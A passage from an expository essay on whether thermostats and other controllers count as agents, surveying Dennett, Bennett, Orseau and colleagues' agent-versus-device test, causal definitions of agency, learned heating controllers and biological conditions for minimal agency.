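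Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, consider a thermostat too simple for there to be any benefit in viewing it in terms of goals and beliefs. Yet a tenant who doesn't know how the thermostat works can use this view to predict correctly that turning the dial to 25 will bring on the heat. Dennett calls the practice a "handy and largely innocuous crutch" for people with limited mechanical aptitude. For him, that usefulness can't settle the question, because he also thinks it would be intolerable if something were a believer for one observer and not for a cleverer one. His imagined Martians, who predict a stockbroker's behaviour from physics alone, miss a pattern by ignoring the stockbroker's beliefs, but it is hard to name a pattern that an engineer misses by ignoring a thermostat's.

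### Bennett's unity condition

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, who mostly agrees with Dennett, thinks the line belongs here. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (1993), he asks why we should ever explain behaviour by beliefs and desires when a chemical explanation goes deeper and can be more precise. One answer is that some movements have no chemical explanation, but nobody believes this any more. Another is that we often don't know the chemistry, which makes beliefs a stopgap. A third is that the choice of stance needs no justification. Bennett finds that much of Dennett's writing sounds like this third answer, which lets us explain even thermostats by beliefs and desires and "makes some people's blood boil".

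His own answer is that beliefs and desires can group together episodes that have nothing else in common. Under his unity condition, intentional concepts are legitimate only when they do this.

Bennett imagines a water animal that waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a trace of a certain chemical. This usually gets it food, but there is no reason to mention what it wants, because one kind of stimulus and one kind of movement cover everything it does. Another animal runs, swims, climbs or kills, depending on whether it has smelled, heard or seen something. No single stimulus or movement is common to all these occasions, but on each one the animal could get food by doing something, and its movement gets it food. We can predict that it will go after a rabbit, even if we can't say how.

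Animals make mistakes, so Bennett counts an occasion if it looks, to an animal with those senses, like a chance to get food. The movement has to be one that would probably bring food if things were as they seem. Suppose an animal snaps at flies and sometimes catches a piece of windblown bark. It might be mistaking the bark for a fly, or it might be after anything small and dark. If it also catches flies in several other ways and passes up every other chance to eat bark, we have grounds for saying that it wants flies and was mistaken about the bark. Dennett had argued that only facts about what evolution selected the behaviour for could settle such cases, but Bennett argues that the rest of the animal's behaviour can settle them.

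The thermostat fails Bennett's unity condition, which requires unity among the things that one device does. The rule "on below 19, off above 21, otherwise no change" covers every episode, and mentioning a desire for warmth doesn't group any episodes that the rule leaves separate. McCarthy saw a benefit in ascribing the same three beliefs to thermostats with quite different mechanisms, but that unifies different devices, and the design stance can already do this, as it does for spring-driven and battery-powered alarm clocks.

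He sees some value in thermostats as examples because they show what he calls the bare skeleton of intentionality, in which a thing does A because it wants G and thinks that A is the way to get G. An ordinary vending machine lacks even this. Its goal can't be to take in coins, because it does nothing to get them. If its goal is to get rid of drinks, every coin it accepts serves that goal, so it can never make a mistake.

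The condition also allows for artefacts. Suppose a climate controller can warm a room by running a heater, opening the blinds on a sunny day, closing a window or drawing warm air down from the attic, and that it chooses among these using a thermometer, a light sensor and a weather forecast. The occasions on which it acts then have little in common except that the room is or soon will be too cold, and its actions have little in common except that they warm the room. Bennett treats justification as a matter of degree, and describing this controller as an agent has some justification, whereas describing the thermostat as one has none.

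One could object that a central program in the controller predicts the effect of each action and picks the warmest result, so a single mechanical description covers all the episodes. But it would be odd if organising a device more tightly around its goal made it less of an agent. Bennett's examples suggest that the descriptions that count against beliefs and desires are those that pair a kind of stimulus with a kind of movement. "Picks whatever it predicts will make the room warmest" doesn't do this, and is very close to saying that the controller acts on what it expects in order to get what it wants.

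### A test with probabilities

Bennett leaves it to judgement how much unity is enough. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, instead describe a system both as an agent and as a device, and calculate which description makes its behaviour more probable.

Described as a *device*, the system follows a rule that gives the probability of each output, based on its inputs and outputs so far. Described as an *agent*, it has a goal. With probability 1 − ε it takes one of the actions that are best for that goal, and with probability ε it takes some other action. An observer doesn't know the rule, the goal or the error rate ε, so the test averages over the possibilities. Let D be the probability that the average device would produce the observed outputs, given the inputs, and let A be the same probability for the average agent. If the observer starts with even odds, Bayes' rule gives

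P(agent | behaviour) = A/(A + D).

For example, a thermostat with a single threshold at 20 degrees might take eight readings, four below 20 and four above, and turn the heater on after each cold reading and off after each warm one.

Under the device hypothesis, the observer doesn't know the probability p that the system switches the heater on when it is cold, and gives every value from 0 to 1 equal weight. The chance of four "on"s in a row is then the average of p⁴, which is 1/5. The chance of four "off"s when it is warm is also 1/5, so D = 1/5 × 1/5 = 1/25.

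On the agent side, suppose that there are three possible goals, with equal weight: to keep the room near 20, to make it as warm as possible and to make it as cold as possible. If k of the T actions are best for a goal, averaging over all error rates gives the behaviour a probability of

1/((T + 1) × C(T, k)),

where C(T, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of T. All eight actions are best for keeping the room near 20, so that goal gives 1/9. Each of the other goals fits only four of the eight actions and gives 1/(9 × 70) = 1/630. The average of the three is A = 4/105.

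The probability that this thermostat is an agent is therefore 20/41, or about 49%.

That figure is close to even by luck, because it depends on which goals are listed. With a fourth goal that fits as badly as the last two, it would be 42%. It also changes as readings accumulate, even if the thermostat stays the same. After 20 cold and 20 warm readings it would be 78%, because this test involves estimating two unknown probabilities for the device description (one for cold and one for warm) and only one for the agent description.

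Orseau and colleagues tried the test on a small grid world, where a triangle moves up, down, left or right among walls and four coloured balloons. The device description predicts the triangle's next move from its last move and what is in the cell ahead, while the agent description assumes its goal is to reach one of the balloons. They chose the triangle's movements themselves. The table gives the negative logarithm of each path's probability under the two descriptions, so lower numbers mean a better fit, and a difference of 7 means the path is about 1,100 times as probable under the better-fitting description.

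| Path | As a device | As an agent | Better description |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | device |
| goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | agent |
| reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | agent |
| turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | device |
| heads for one balloon, then for another | 64.5 | 30.3 | agent |
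| moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | device (92%) |

The inefficient path to the blue balloon is probably the most impressive result. The balloon is hard to reach, so reaching it is strong evidence of a goal, even if the system wastes 30 steps. The path that changes direction counts as an agent's only because Orseau and colleagues allowed for agents that occasionally switch goals. Without this allowance, the agent description scores 92.1, which is worse than the device description.

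Other results are less informative. The test classifies the random path as a device because it offers only two descriptions, and neither fits well. Orseau and colleagues admit that, for the path along the walls, one might say the triangle "wants to avoid walls", but that goal wasn't among the four listed.

### Why the thermostat sits on the edge

Orseau and colleagues place the thermostat "on the knife edge" between device and agent, since "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature close to the target" are about equally simple descriptions. They contrast it with a falling stone and a program that plays Go. Saying that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, so physics gives a simpler description. The Go program is a network that takes the board position as input and returns a move without searching ahead. It is as reactive as a thermostat,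 but a full description of its mechanism would be an enormous list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is short.

In the general version of the test, a description that takes ℓ bits to write down gets a starting weight of 2^−ℓ, so each extra bit halves the weight. If a rule and a goal predict exactly the same switching, watching the thermostat can't change the odds between them, which depend only on the lengths of their descriptions. If the goal takes three more bits to describe than the rule, the odds stay at 8 to 1 against describing the thermostat as an agent. Three bits is less than it takes to store one typed letter, so a small change in the language of description could reverse which description is favoured.

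A further complication is that a program for a device can itself contain a planner and a goal, so a device description never has to be much longer than an agent description. To prevent this, Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising descriptions that take a long time to compute. But agents then have an unfair advantage, because the penalty doesn't count their planning, and nearly everything may look like an agent. To correct for that, they suggest penalising long goals twice as heavily. These adjustments are reasonable, but people make them to get sensible answers about cases they have already classified.

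A later measure avoids the comparison with devices, and the thermostat does much better on it. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how much better a goal predicts a system's choices than random guessing does. In their example, a mouse can go left or right, with cheese on one side. A prediction's score is the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the mouse's actual choice. Guessing gives each side a probability of 1/2, so it scores −0.69. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction based on wanting cheese scores −0.50 on average. The mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese has a goal-directedness of 0.69, the maximum for two options.

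By this measure, a thermostat that always heats when it is cold and never when it is warm also gets 0.69 per decision. A thermostat that always does the reverse gets the same score, because the measure scores perfect success and perfect failure equally. The score shows that the first thermostat's match with the goal is not a coincidence, but it can't show that the goal describes the thermostat better than the rule does, because the rule isn't part of the comparison.

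Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, object that such measures also leave open which goal a system has. They don't show whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese or any cheese, or whether it would still go if it could eat the cheese only tomorrow. A thermostat's goal could be to keep the hall near 20 degrees, to keep its own sensor at that temperature, or to keep the hall there only while the gas bill is paid. On an ordinary winter's night, all of these goals would get the same score. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, and that a score only indicates how well a formal model fits a system. Dennett could agree that the score only indicates fit but still hold that goal-directedness can be measured objectively, because for him how well a description fits is the objective fact that matters.

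### Acting as if it had goals and beliefs

An observer might want to know all the goals and beliefs that would fit a system before asking which fit best. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) work this out mathematically in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*. They leave open whether a "true" agent needs something more, and think it valuable to explain the sense in which even a thermostat behaves as though it were an agent.

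On one account, a system acts as if it had a goal if its policy is at least as likely as any other to produce at least one "success" in an imagined environment. The policy covers how the system would respond to any series of inputs, including those it has never met. The environment sends the system inputs, reacts to its actions, and at each step may or may not produce a success, which the system can't necessarily detect. For a thermostat, success could mean that a guest who arrives at an unknown time finds the room comfortable.

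The imagined environment represents both what the system believes and what it wants, so it needn't resemble the real environment. For example, a thermostat in an empty house may act as if it expected a guest.

McGregor and colleagues prove that these attributions can be kept up to date. If a policy is best for some environment, then after any action and input, the rest of the policy is best for an updated version of that environment. The update follows Bayes' rule, based on what the system has just sensed and the added assumption that it hasn't succeeded yet.

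The twist sounds strange but is quite sensible. Suppose someone wants to get a message to a friend and can't tell whether the first attempt worked. With probability 0.9 it did, and the friend has left for the station. Otherwise the friend is still at home. A second message to the station can arrive only if the first one did, so it would leave the chance of getting through at least once at 0.9. A second message to the house raises the chance to 1. The sender should therefore act as if the first attempt had failed, even though it probably worked. (One can recover the ordinary form of Bayes' rule by choosing an environment in which success can happen only once.)

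These are not the only possible readings. McGregor and colleagues prove that every deterministic policy is the only optimal policy in some environment. In one such environment, the system can never succeed once it departs from the policy. This resembles the earlier result that every policy maximises some utility function, but here the observer can invent the system's beliefs as well as its goals. For example, an observer could describe a thermostat as believing that it can never succeed unless it switches at exactly 19 and 21 degrees.

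A policy that includes randomness can't be the only best one, because the policies it mixes would each do equally well alone. Limits on memory can change this. Suppose a driver has to leave a motorway at the second exit, but can't tell the exits apart or remember having passed one. Always turning off and never turning off both fail, but tossing a coin at each exit works one time in four, which is the best a driver without memory can do. McGregor and colleagues show that in a case like this, one can't always attribute beliefs that update in the way described above.

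The companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), says that its results call into question whether agents and non-agents can be told apart in the way Orseau and colleagues propose. That seems right if the test is meant to find behaviour that only an agent could produce, because no such behaviour exists. But the test compares how simply each description accounts for the behaviour, and the environment that punishes every deviation from the policy is no simpler than the policy itself, so it would get very little weight. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework lacks this part of Dennett's idea. It establishes which attributions are consistent, but not which are natural or useful, and they suspect that the attribution in which a system must do exactly what it does will rarely if ever be fruitful.

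A related theorem shows how little a thermostat has to believe. The theorem, from *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025), applies to any system that keeps things within a range that an observer regards as good. To do this, the system and its surroundings must be in some set of joint states that are all good and that lead only to one another. The observer can then interpret each internal state of the system as a belief that the surroundings are in one of the conditions that can accompany that state. These beliefs change consistently, like those of a careful person who rules out possibilities on receiving new information and sometimes forgets some of it.

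Suppose the thermostat with thresholds at 19 and 21 degrees takes a reading every minute, and the good range is 18.9 to 21.1 degrees. At the heating and cooling rates used earlier, the room changes by less than 0.1 degrees between readings. The thermostat's two internal states are "on", when the room can be anywhere from 18.9 to 21 degrees, and "off", when it can be anywhere from 19 to 21.1. The theorem therefore lets us say that the thermostat believes the room is in the range for its current state. The two possible beliefs differ only in the outermost tenth of a degree at each end.

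Virgo and colleagues call an interpretation trivial when the beliefs it assigns don't depend on the system's state. Their example is a doorstop, which has only one state and so can be assigned only one belief about the door. A detective, whose beliefs change with every clue, is at the other extreme. By this calculation, the thermostat is much closer to the doorstop. It controls the temperature well, but its one bit of memory carries very little information about the temperature.

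### Whether the description holds in new situations

All of these methods fit a description to a system's behaviour, and a description that fits everything the system has done so far may fail when circumstances change. This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on the intentional stance, because calling a system an agent with a certain goal seems to tell us what it will do in new situations. If "agent" only means that the stance has predicted the system's behaviour well so far, we still need a reason to expect its predictions to remain accurate.

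The earlier case of the electrician who mistakenly wired a thermostat to an air conditioner illustrates the problem. Before the mistake, the probability that the thermostat was an agent was 49%, based on eight readings. Suppose it now takes four more readings below 20 and turns the switch on each time, making the room colder. If it is a device, it has switched on at all eight cold readings, so D = 1/9 × 1/5 = 1/45. If it is an agent, each of the three goals now fits either eight or four of the twelve actions, which gives 1/(13 × 495) = 1/6435 in every case. The probability that the thermostat is an agent drops to 1/144, or 0.7%, because the desire for a room near 20 degrees explained the first eight actions about as well as the rule did but predicted the last four far worse.

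This calculation assumes that an agent would have known about the change. Someone could still describe the thermostat as an agent by saying that it still wants a warm room and wrongly believes that the switch controls a heater. But we can only know which false belief to ascribe by looking at the rule and seeing what the thermostat will do.

Mechanical descriptions can fail in new situations too. The rule "on below 19" will stop working if the sensor corrodes, just as the alarm clock's design doesn't tell us how it will behave in liquid helium. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, an essay on AI safety, makes the same comparison. It argues that to be an agent is to be reliably predictable by the intentional strategy, and that a system's inner workings are secondary. But it also says that understanding the mechanism seems the best way to predict how a system will respond to new kinds of input.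 These claims are compatible, but together they imply that knowing something is an agent may be less useful than one would hope.

Dennett's partial answer is that the richer a system's connections to the world, the more likely it is to register a change in its surroundings and move into a state that suits them. A controller that can detect people shivering might also detect that its "heater" is blowing cold air. For such systems, coping with new situations is part of what made the intentional description a good one. This doesn't explain why they cope, and Dennett recognises that saying designers or evolution made a system rational is true but not very informative.

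Bennett argues that an explanation by beliefs and desires has to support predictions, so it can't rest on a pattern that held only by coincidence. Suppose we have seen an animal get food by running, swimming, climbing and killing, and now it can get food only by digging. If each of those earlier actions depends on a separate mechanism, they are no evidence that it will dig.

Bennett gives two possible reasons, either of which is enough on its own. One is evolution. The animal inherited its many mechanisms because they got food for its ancestors, so it is no coincidence that they all get food, and it wouldn't be surprising if there were another for digging. The other is learning. If the animal pursues food and can learn from experience which movements bring it, it may well have learned to dig when we weren't watching.

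An ordinary thermostat neither evolved nor learns, but Bennett remarks in passing that a suitable kind of special creation would also suffice, and engineering is creation of that kind. Someone who buys the controller with the blinds and the attic fan can reasonably expect it to cope with situations in which they have never seen it, such as a sunny morning after a power cut, because its designers presumably chose its mechanisms to keep rooms warm. That expectation is only as reliable as the designers' foresight, which probably covered power cuts but may well not have covered an electrician connecting the wrong wire.

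## Whether the device would act differently if its actions had different effects

If an electrician mistakenly wired a thermostat to an air conditioner instead of a heater, the thermostat would keep switching as before. A person who found that a dial marked "heat" made the room colder would soon stop turning it up. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this difference to define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world.

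The argument starts from Dennett's idea that reasons move agents. A firm sets its price because it expects that price to earn the most, so it would charge a different one if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe stops the water as well as anything could, but it wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider.

### A mouse on ice

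In the paper's main example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth 0.

A mouse that chooses right can succeed in two ways. It can land on the right when the cheese is there, or slip to the left when the cheese is on the left. The value of choosing right is therefore

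pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7.

Choosing left is worth the other 0.3. If the cheese is on the right with probability only 0.1, the two values swap, and a mouse that knows this will go left. Other changes give the following results:

| Chance of moving as intended | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Value of right | Value of left | Best choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
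| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |
| 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.45 | right |

The last two rows show why a single experiment can mislead. The best choice stays the same if someone changes the ice and the cheese together, or makes only a small change to the cheese. An experimenter who saw the mouse keep going right in these cases couldn't conclude that it doesn't care about cheese. To test that, the experimenter has to change one thing at a time, by enough to alter the best choice.

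### Changes before and after the policy is chosen

Kenton and colleagues use object-level variables and mechanism variables. Object-level variables describe what happens on one occasion, such as which way the mouse chooses, where it ends up and whether it gets the cheese. Each has a mechanism variable that determines how it depends on the other object-level variables. The mechanism variables here are the mouse's policy, the slipperiness of the ice and the usual place of the cheese.

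Suppose an experimenter puts the mouse on the ice every day. If the experimenter permanently moves the cheese to the left, the mouse can learn this and change its policy. This is a pre-policy intervention, a change made before the policy is chosen. But the experimenter could instead wait until the mouse has settled on going right, then move the cheese for just one day without giving any sign. The mouse will go right and find nothing. Because this change came after the mouse chose its policy, its failure to respond isn't evidence that it isn't an agent.

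The definition therefore applies only to changes that the system can learn about. This is easy to arrange with people, because we can tell them what has changed.

Kenton and colleagues turn the idea into a procedure made up of algorithms. The first algorithm holds all the variables fixed except two, varies one of these, and checks whether the other responds. When one mechanism responds to another, it runs two further experiments:

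- It cuts the varied variable off from everything that variable affects. If the mouse's position no longer made any difference to whether it got the cheese, the mouse would stop responding to changes in the ice. It would still respond to changes in where the cheese is, so it wants the cheese for its own sake and a good position only as a means.
- It cuts the mouse's choice off from its effects. If the mouse ended up in the same place whatever it chose, its policy should stop responding to the cheese. A policy that kept responding would be doing so for some other reason.

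A second algorithm uses the results to label some variables as decisions and others as the goals of those decisions. A third does the reverse, deriving the links between mechanisms from a diagram of decisions and goals.

The same experiments can separate a system's aims from its side effects. Kenton and colleagues consider a program that recommends content and learns from people's past clicks. If the content affected people's opinions differently, training would produce a program that made different recommendations. The program's influence on opinions is then part of how it gets clicks, even if nobody intended this.

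Kenton and colleagues prove that the first two algorithms find exactly the right decisions and goals, but the proof needs five assumptions. These include that agents always choose optimally and that only decisions respond in the way the two further experiments detect. The second comes close to assuming that the definition is correct. They acknowledge that without all five assumptions, the procedure may label something as a decision when it isn't one. It also mistakenly labels two agents with the same goal, such as a person and a robot helper, as a single agent.

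### Swapping the heater

Kenton and colleagues imagine changing a thermostat's heater so that it cools the room. An existing thermostat would keep following its old rule, so it isn't an agent by their definition.

A device can act differently without changing its rule. If someone opens a window on a cold night, the thermostat will run the heater for longer. This looks like adaptation, but the rule is still "on below 19, off above 21". The thermostat uses feedback to correct the room's temperature and has no mechanism for correcting the rule.

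If the designers had known that the device would control a cooler, however, they would have made it switch on above 21 and off below 19. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat together with its creation process is an agent. A thermostat already on the wall cannot adapt to controlling a cooler, but an engineer who learns of the change in time can still choose a different rule.

Kenton and colleagues reach the same conclusion about reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its policy to get more of them. Developers often freeze the policy when training ends. If the effects of its actions then change, the policy stays the same, although training in the changed environment would have produced a different one. So they count the training process as an agent, but generally not the policy it produces.

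Interpretation is not part of this definition. A thermostat that sorts a reading of 18.7 into the category "too cold" still doesn't meet it, and the mouse does, whatever goes on in its head. If the definition is right, step 3 of the argument from interpretation uses the wrong criterion for agency.

### Two identical rules

Lambert's textbook on training language models, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), introduces reinforcement learning with a thermostat that has to discover its own rule. The thermostat gets a reward of 1 when the room is within two degrees of 70 degrees Fahrenheit, and 0 otherwise. At first it turns the heater on and off at random, and the temperature swings wildly. After much trial and error, it might settle on the rule "on below 70, otherwise off".

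Suppose a thermostat that learned its rule by trial and error stops learning, and an engineer writes the same rule into a second thermostat. Dretske's account distinguishes the two by their histories, but the causal definition treats them alike. Neither rule would change by itself if the heater became a cooler, but each would have been different if the heater had been a cooler from the start. Under the causal definition, it doesn't matter that the engineer understood why the rule works, while trial and error involved no understanding.

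How a rule was made still matters in a more limited way, because the engineer and the trial-and-error process respond to different things. If gas became very expensive, an engineer might write a rule that heated less. Trial and error would produce the same rule as before, since the reward ignores cost. If the heater stayed hot for ten minutes after switching off and the engineer didn't know this, trial and error might settle on a lower threshold, while the engineer would still write 70. Lambert notes that whether the learned rule is the best one depends on how the room heats and cools.

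A thermostat that *keeps* learning could come to act differently if its actions had different effects. For example, it might store a score for turning the switch on when the room is cold. After each attempt, it multiplies the old score by 0.9, then adds 0.1 if the room got closer to the target. After a long run of success, this score is very close to 1. Leaving the switch off has a score of 0.5, because sunshine warms the room about half the time.

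Once the electrician has connected the air conditioner, every attempt to warm the room fails. The score for "on" drops to 0.9, then 0.81, and is 0.48 after seven failures. The thermostat then starts leaving the switch off when the room is cold. It has changed its policy, without an engineer's help, because its actions now have different effects.

### A learned heating controller in Madrid

Learned controllers used in practice are usually frozen, meaning that they no longer learn once training ends. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control*, Manjavacas, Suárez-Caro and colleagues (2026) tested one in an occupied house in Madrid. Every half hour, it set the temperature of the water from the heat pump and opened or closed the underfloor heating valves.

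The controller learned in a simulated copy of the house. Its reward penalised electricity use and rooms outside their comfort range, with a smaller penalty for electricity when rooms were uncomfortable. It trained for 200 simulated winters, making over a million decisions. The simulation varied the weather and sometimes changed the set-points to other values between 19 and 21 degrees, as residents might.

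The controller then ran in the real house from 24 March to 5 April 2026 without further training. Manjavacas and colleagues report only minor departures from the comfort range, with brief peaks less than a degree too warm in one part of the house. Sunshine sometimes kept warming rooms after the controller had closed their valves. The trial shows that such a controller can manage the heating of a real house in mild weather, but not that it is better than an ordinary controller, because the two weren't compared in the same house.

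An earlier experiment, done entirely in simulation, comes closer to the causal test. Manjavacas and colleagues trained a controller for a smaller house in Stockholm's climate, then tested it on versions of the house with leakier walls, different windows or aged materials. On average, temperatures were outside the comfort range by only about 0.1 degrees in most versions and by about 0.2 to 0.5 degrees in a few. The controller used more energy in every degraded version.

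The learned policy didn't adapt in the causal sense, although Manjavacas and colleagues take this result as a sign that it can adapt. The rooms lost heat faster, which changed the readings, and the same policy responded with more heating, much as a thermostat does when a window is open. Heating also still warmed every simulated house, so the simulations didn't test anything like a swapped heater.

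The policy did change when people intervened. Two of the readings in the simulation weren't available in the real house, so the developers retrained the controller without them. They also found that showers combined with open bathroom doors made the air much more humid than in the simulation, and they changed the simulated house to match. This fits the verdict of Kenton and colleagues quite well, since the developers and the training process together did the adapting.

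### What counts as a policy

The causal test requires distinguishing a system's policy from the information the policy uses. Suppose an engineer adds a second sensor at the heater's outlet, and a rule that reverses "on" and "off" if the outlet blew cold air the last time it ran. This thermostat would correct for the electrician's mistake. One could say that its policy changes when the effects of its switch change, or that it has a single, unchanging policy with two inputs.

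The thermostat fails the test either way. If the policy covers both inputs, the thermostat doesn't adapt. If the policy covers only the room's temperature, it does adapt, but it fails when an experimenter disconnects the switch and leaves the unit running all the time. The outlet still blows cold air, so the thermostat still reverses its rule, even though doing so no longer has any effect. For a learning thermostat, "on" and "off" would now earn the same reward, so it would have no reason to prefer the reversed rule.

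One could also describe the learning thermostat's whole program as a fixed policy whose input is everything that has happened so far, because the part that updates the scores never changes. If that description were right, the learning thermostat would fail the test, and perhaps people would too.

Commenters on the forum LessWrong raised this problem under *Discovering Agents*, a post that summarises the paper. One wrote that to apply the definition to a physical system, we first need to know what counts as a policy, and asked whether a spinal reflex does. Roman Leventov objected that people can change their policy after a single event, so it is risky to assume that policies stay fixed during one interaction.

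One of the researchers replied that we can find the division by looking at repeated rounds. The paper's example is a program that repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payouts. Its second choice depends on how the first turned out. Over many rounds, the payouts come to shape the program's settled way of choosing, which is its policy. By this method, the learning thermostat's policy is the rule it ends up with, and the thermostat passes the test. The reply works well for heating a room every day, but less well for a one-time decision, such as whether to emigrate.

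Adlam and colleagues argue that a system can choose the best action across a wide range of circumstances only if it in effect carries a world-model and keeps using it. They reject the alternative of a lookup table, in which an engineer might store a suitable response to every possible change so that the system never has to learn. The outlet sensor handles one swap, but not a heater that works only at night or one that heats the neighbour's flat.

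*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) makes a similar distinction for software. It requires an agent to have a "policy generator", which works out what to do from goals, observations, memory and available capabilities. A Kubernetes operator is a control program that keeps software in a specified state, much as a thermostat keeps a room at a set temperature. It is not an agent under this requirement because its policy is fixed.

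### Where the process ends

Kenton and colleagues do not count the rock in the pipe as an agent, and they see this as an advantage over the test by Orseau and colleagues. That test is based only on what a system actually does, so it might count the rock as an agent.

But suppose a plumber picked the rock to block the pipe. The plumber would have picked a bigger one for a wider pipe, so the rock together with its selection passes the test, even if it is physically identical to one that rolled in by chance. Spoons and doorstops also pass if we include how they were made or chosen. So when a thermostat passes together with its creation process, this shows only that the process included people who knew what they wanted.

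Kenton and colleagues have an example that makes this clearer. A designer draws a blueprint for a thermometer, someone builds the thermometer, and its readings are correct or incorrect. What their procedure labels as a decision depends on which of these variables the observer includes:

| Variables included | Decision | Goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| blueprint, thermometer, correctness | blueprint | correctness |
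| thermometer, correctness | thermometer | correctness |
| blueprint, thermometer | blueprint | thermometer |

In the second row, the thermometer counts as a decision because people would have built a different one for a different temperature scale. Kenton and colleagues find this reasonable, since somebody decided what kind of thermometer to make. Kenton expects that leaving out detail will usually change which variables count as decisions rather than whether there is any agency, but has no results confirming this.

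The process can also extend much further back. Asked about the spinal reflex, the researcher on LessWrong said it would have been different if humans had evolved in a different world. On this view, the reflex reflects a decision by evolution, just as the thermostat inherits its agency from its designers. This is consistent, but it implies that evolution is an agent and every useful organ is one of its decisions, which many people will find hard to accept.

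The same researcher suggested a narrower category of "proper agents", which are agents in themselves and don't merely inherit agency from whatever made them. People qualify because they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again, but an ant probably doesn't quite. This category suits the question about machines better, because the question is whether the machine on the wall is an agent, not whether its engineer is. An ordinary thermostat and the frozen controller in Madrid aren't proper agents. The thermostat that gives up after seven failures arguably is, though its abilities are very limited.

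### Later changes to the definition

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, define an agent as something that responds rationally to some utility function in every context. They point out that everything meets this definition, because any response is rational under a constant utility function. So they require a *non-trivial* agent to follow different policies in at least two contexts.

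Under this addition, a thermostat whose utility function rewards it for following its own rule is also only a trivial agent, because it follows the same rule whether it is connected to a heater or a cooler. The jammed thermostat is trivial for the same reason.

In *Agency from a causal perspective* (2023), MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, including several of the researchers behind the original definition, treat adaptation as a matter of degree. A species may adapt to cold by growing thicker fur over many generations, whereas a person who feels cold puts on a coat. One can measure how quickly a system adapts, how well it performs afterwards, how many kinds of change it can handle and how many different goals it can take on. The learning thermostat adapts within seven attempts, but only to changes that affect its one score.

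MacDermott and colleagues also list other dimensions of agency, including how many options a system has, how much influence its actions have and how much it perceives. They rank a human above a fish and a fish above a thermostat. The 2022 definition excluded the thermostat, but this ranking includes it at a low level because it has two options and some influence on the room, even though it can't adapt its rule. Someone who wants a yes or no answer still has to decide how much of each dimension is enough.

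## Stricter requirements: a boundary, goals of its own, and who draws the line

A thermostat that learns to leave a miswired switch alone can adapt, but its target temperature still matters only to people. Some philosophers and scientists therefore don't count it as an agent, however well it reads and responds to its inputs. They think an agent has to be a thing in its own right, with something at stake in what it does.

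### Three conditions and a bacterium

In 2009, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency*, complained that most definitions of agency, including Russell and Norvig's, rely on words such as "perceiving" and "acting" without explaining them. They started from a description they expected nobody to dispute: an agent is a system that does something by itself, according to certain goals or norms, within a specific environment. From this they drew three conditions:

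- *Individuality*: the system marks itself off from its surroundings and doesn't need an observer to draw the line.
- *Interactional asymmetry*: the system is the active source of what happens between it and its surroundings.
- *Normativity*: the system regulates what it does by norms of its own, so it can succeed or fail by its own standards.

They hold that an agent must meet all three, and that anything that does so is at least a minimal agent. Their examples show how a system can meet some conditions and not others:

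| Case | Marks itself off | Source of the activity | Own norms | Agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gas in a container | no | no | no | no |
| cell during passive osmosis | yes | no | yes, if it benefits the cell | no |
| person with a Parkinson's tremor | yes | yes | no | no |
| kitten whose mother is warming it | yes | no | yes | no |
| bacterium swimming towards food | yes | yes | yes | yes |

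The last column applies only to the interaction named in each row. The person with the tremor is an agent when reaching for a cup, and so is the kitten when it crawls towards its mother.

The argument for requiring individuality is that an observer could otherwise group things in any way. Someone may call a table, a lamp, a pen and a computer a "workplace", but nothing in these objects makes them a unit. The philosopher Hans Jonas held that people give an artefact its identity, whereas a living thing has its own. Barandiaran and colleagues add that leaving the boundary to an observer leads to a regress. The observer is also an agent, so a second observer would have to say where the first one ends, and so on. An organism avoids this regress because it makes its own boundary.

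They then describe the kind of organisation that would meet all three conditions. It is a network of processes in which each depends on at least one other and enables at least one other, so any of them would run down in isolation. The network depends on its surroundings and adjusts its interaction with them in ways that help keep some of its own processes going.

A bacterium fits this description well. Its metabolism builds its membrane, the membrane holds the metabolism together, and both need food. The bacterium swims by rotating thin filaments called flagella. By changing how often they reverse direction, it tends to move towards higher concentrations of food, which keeps its metabolism going. The gut bacterium *E. coli* does this without a map or any access to its own position in space. It senses its surroundings only as a series of rises and falls in one concentration.

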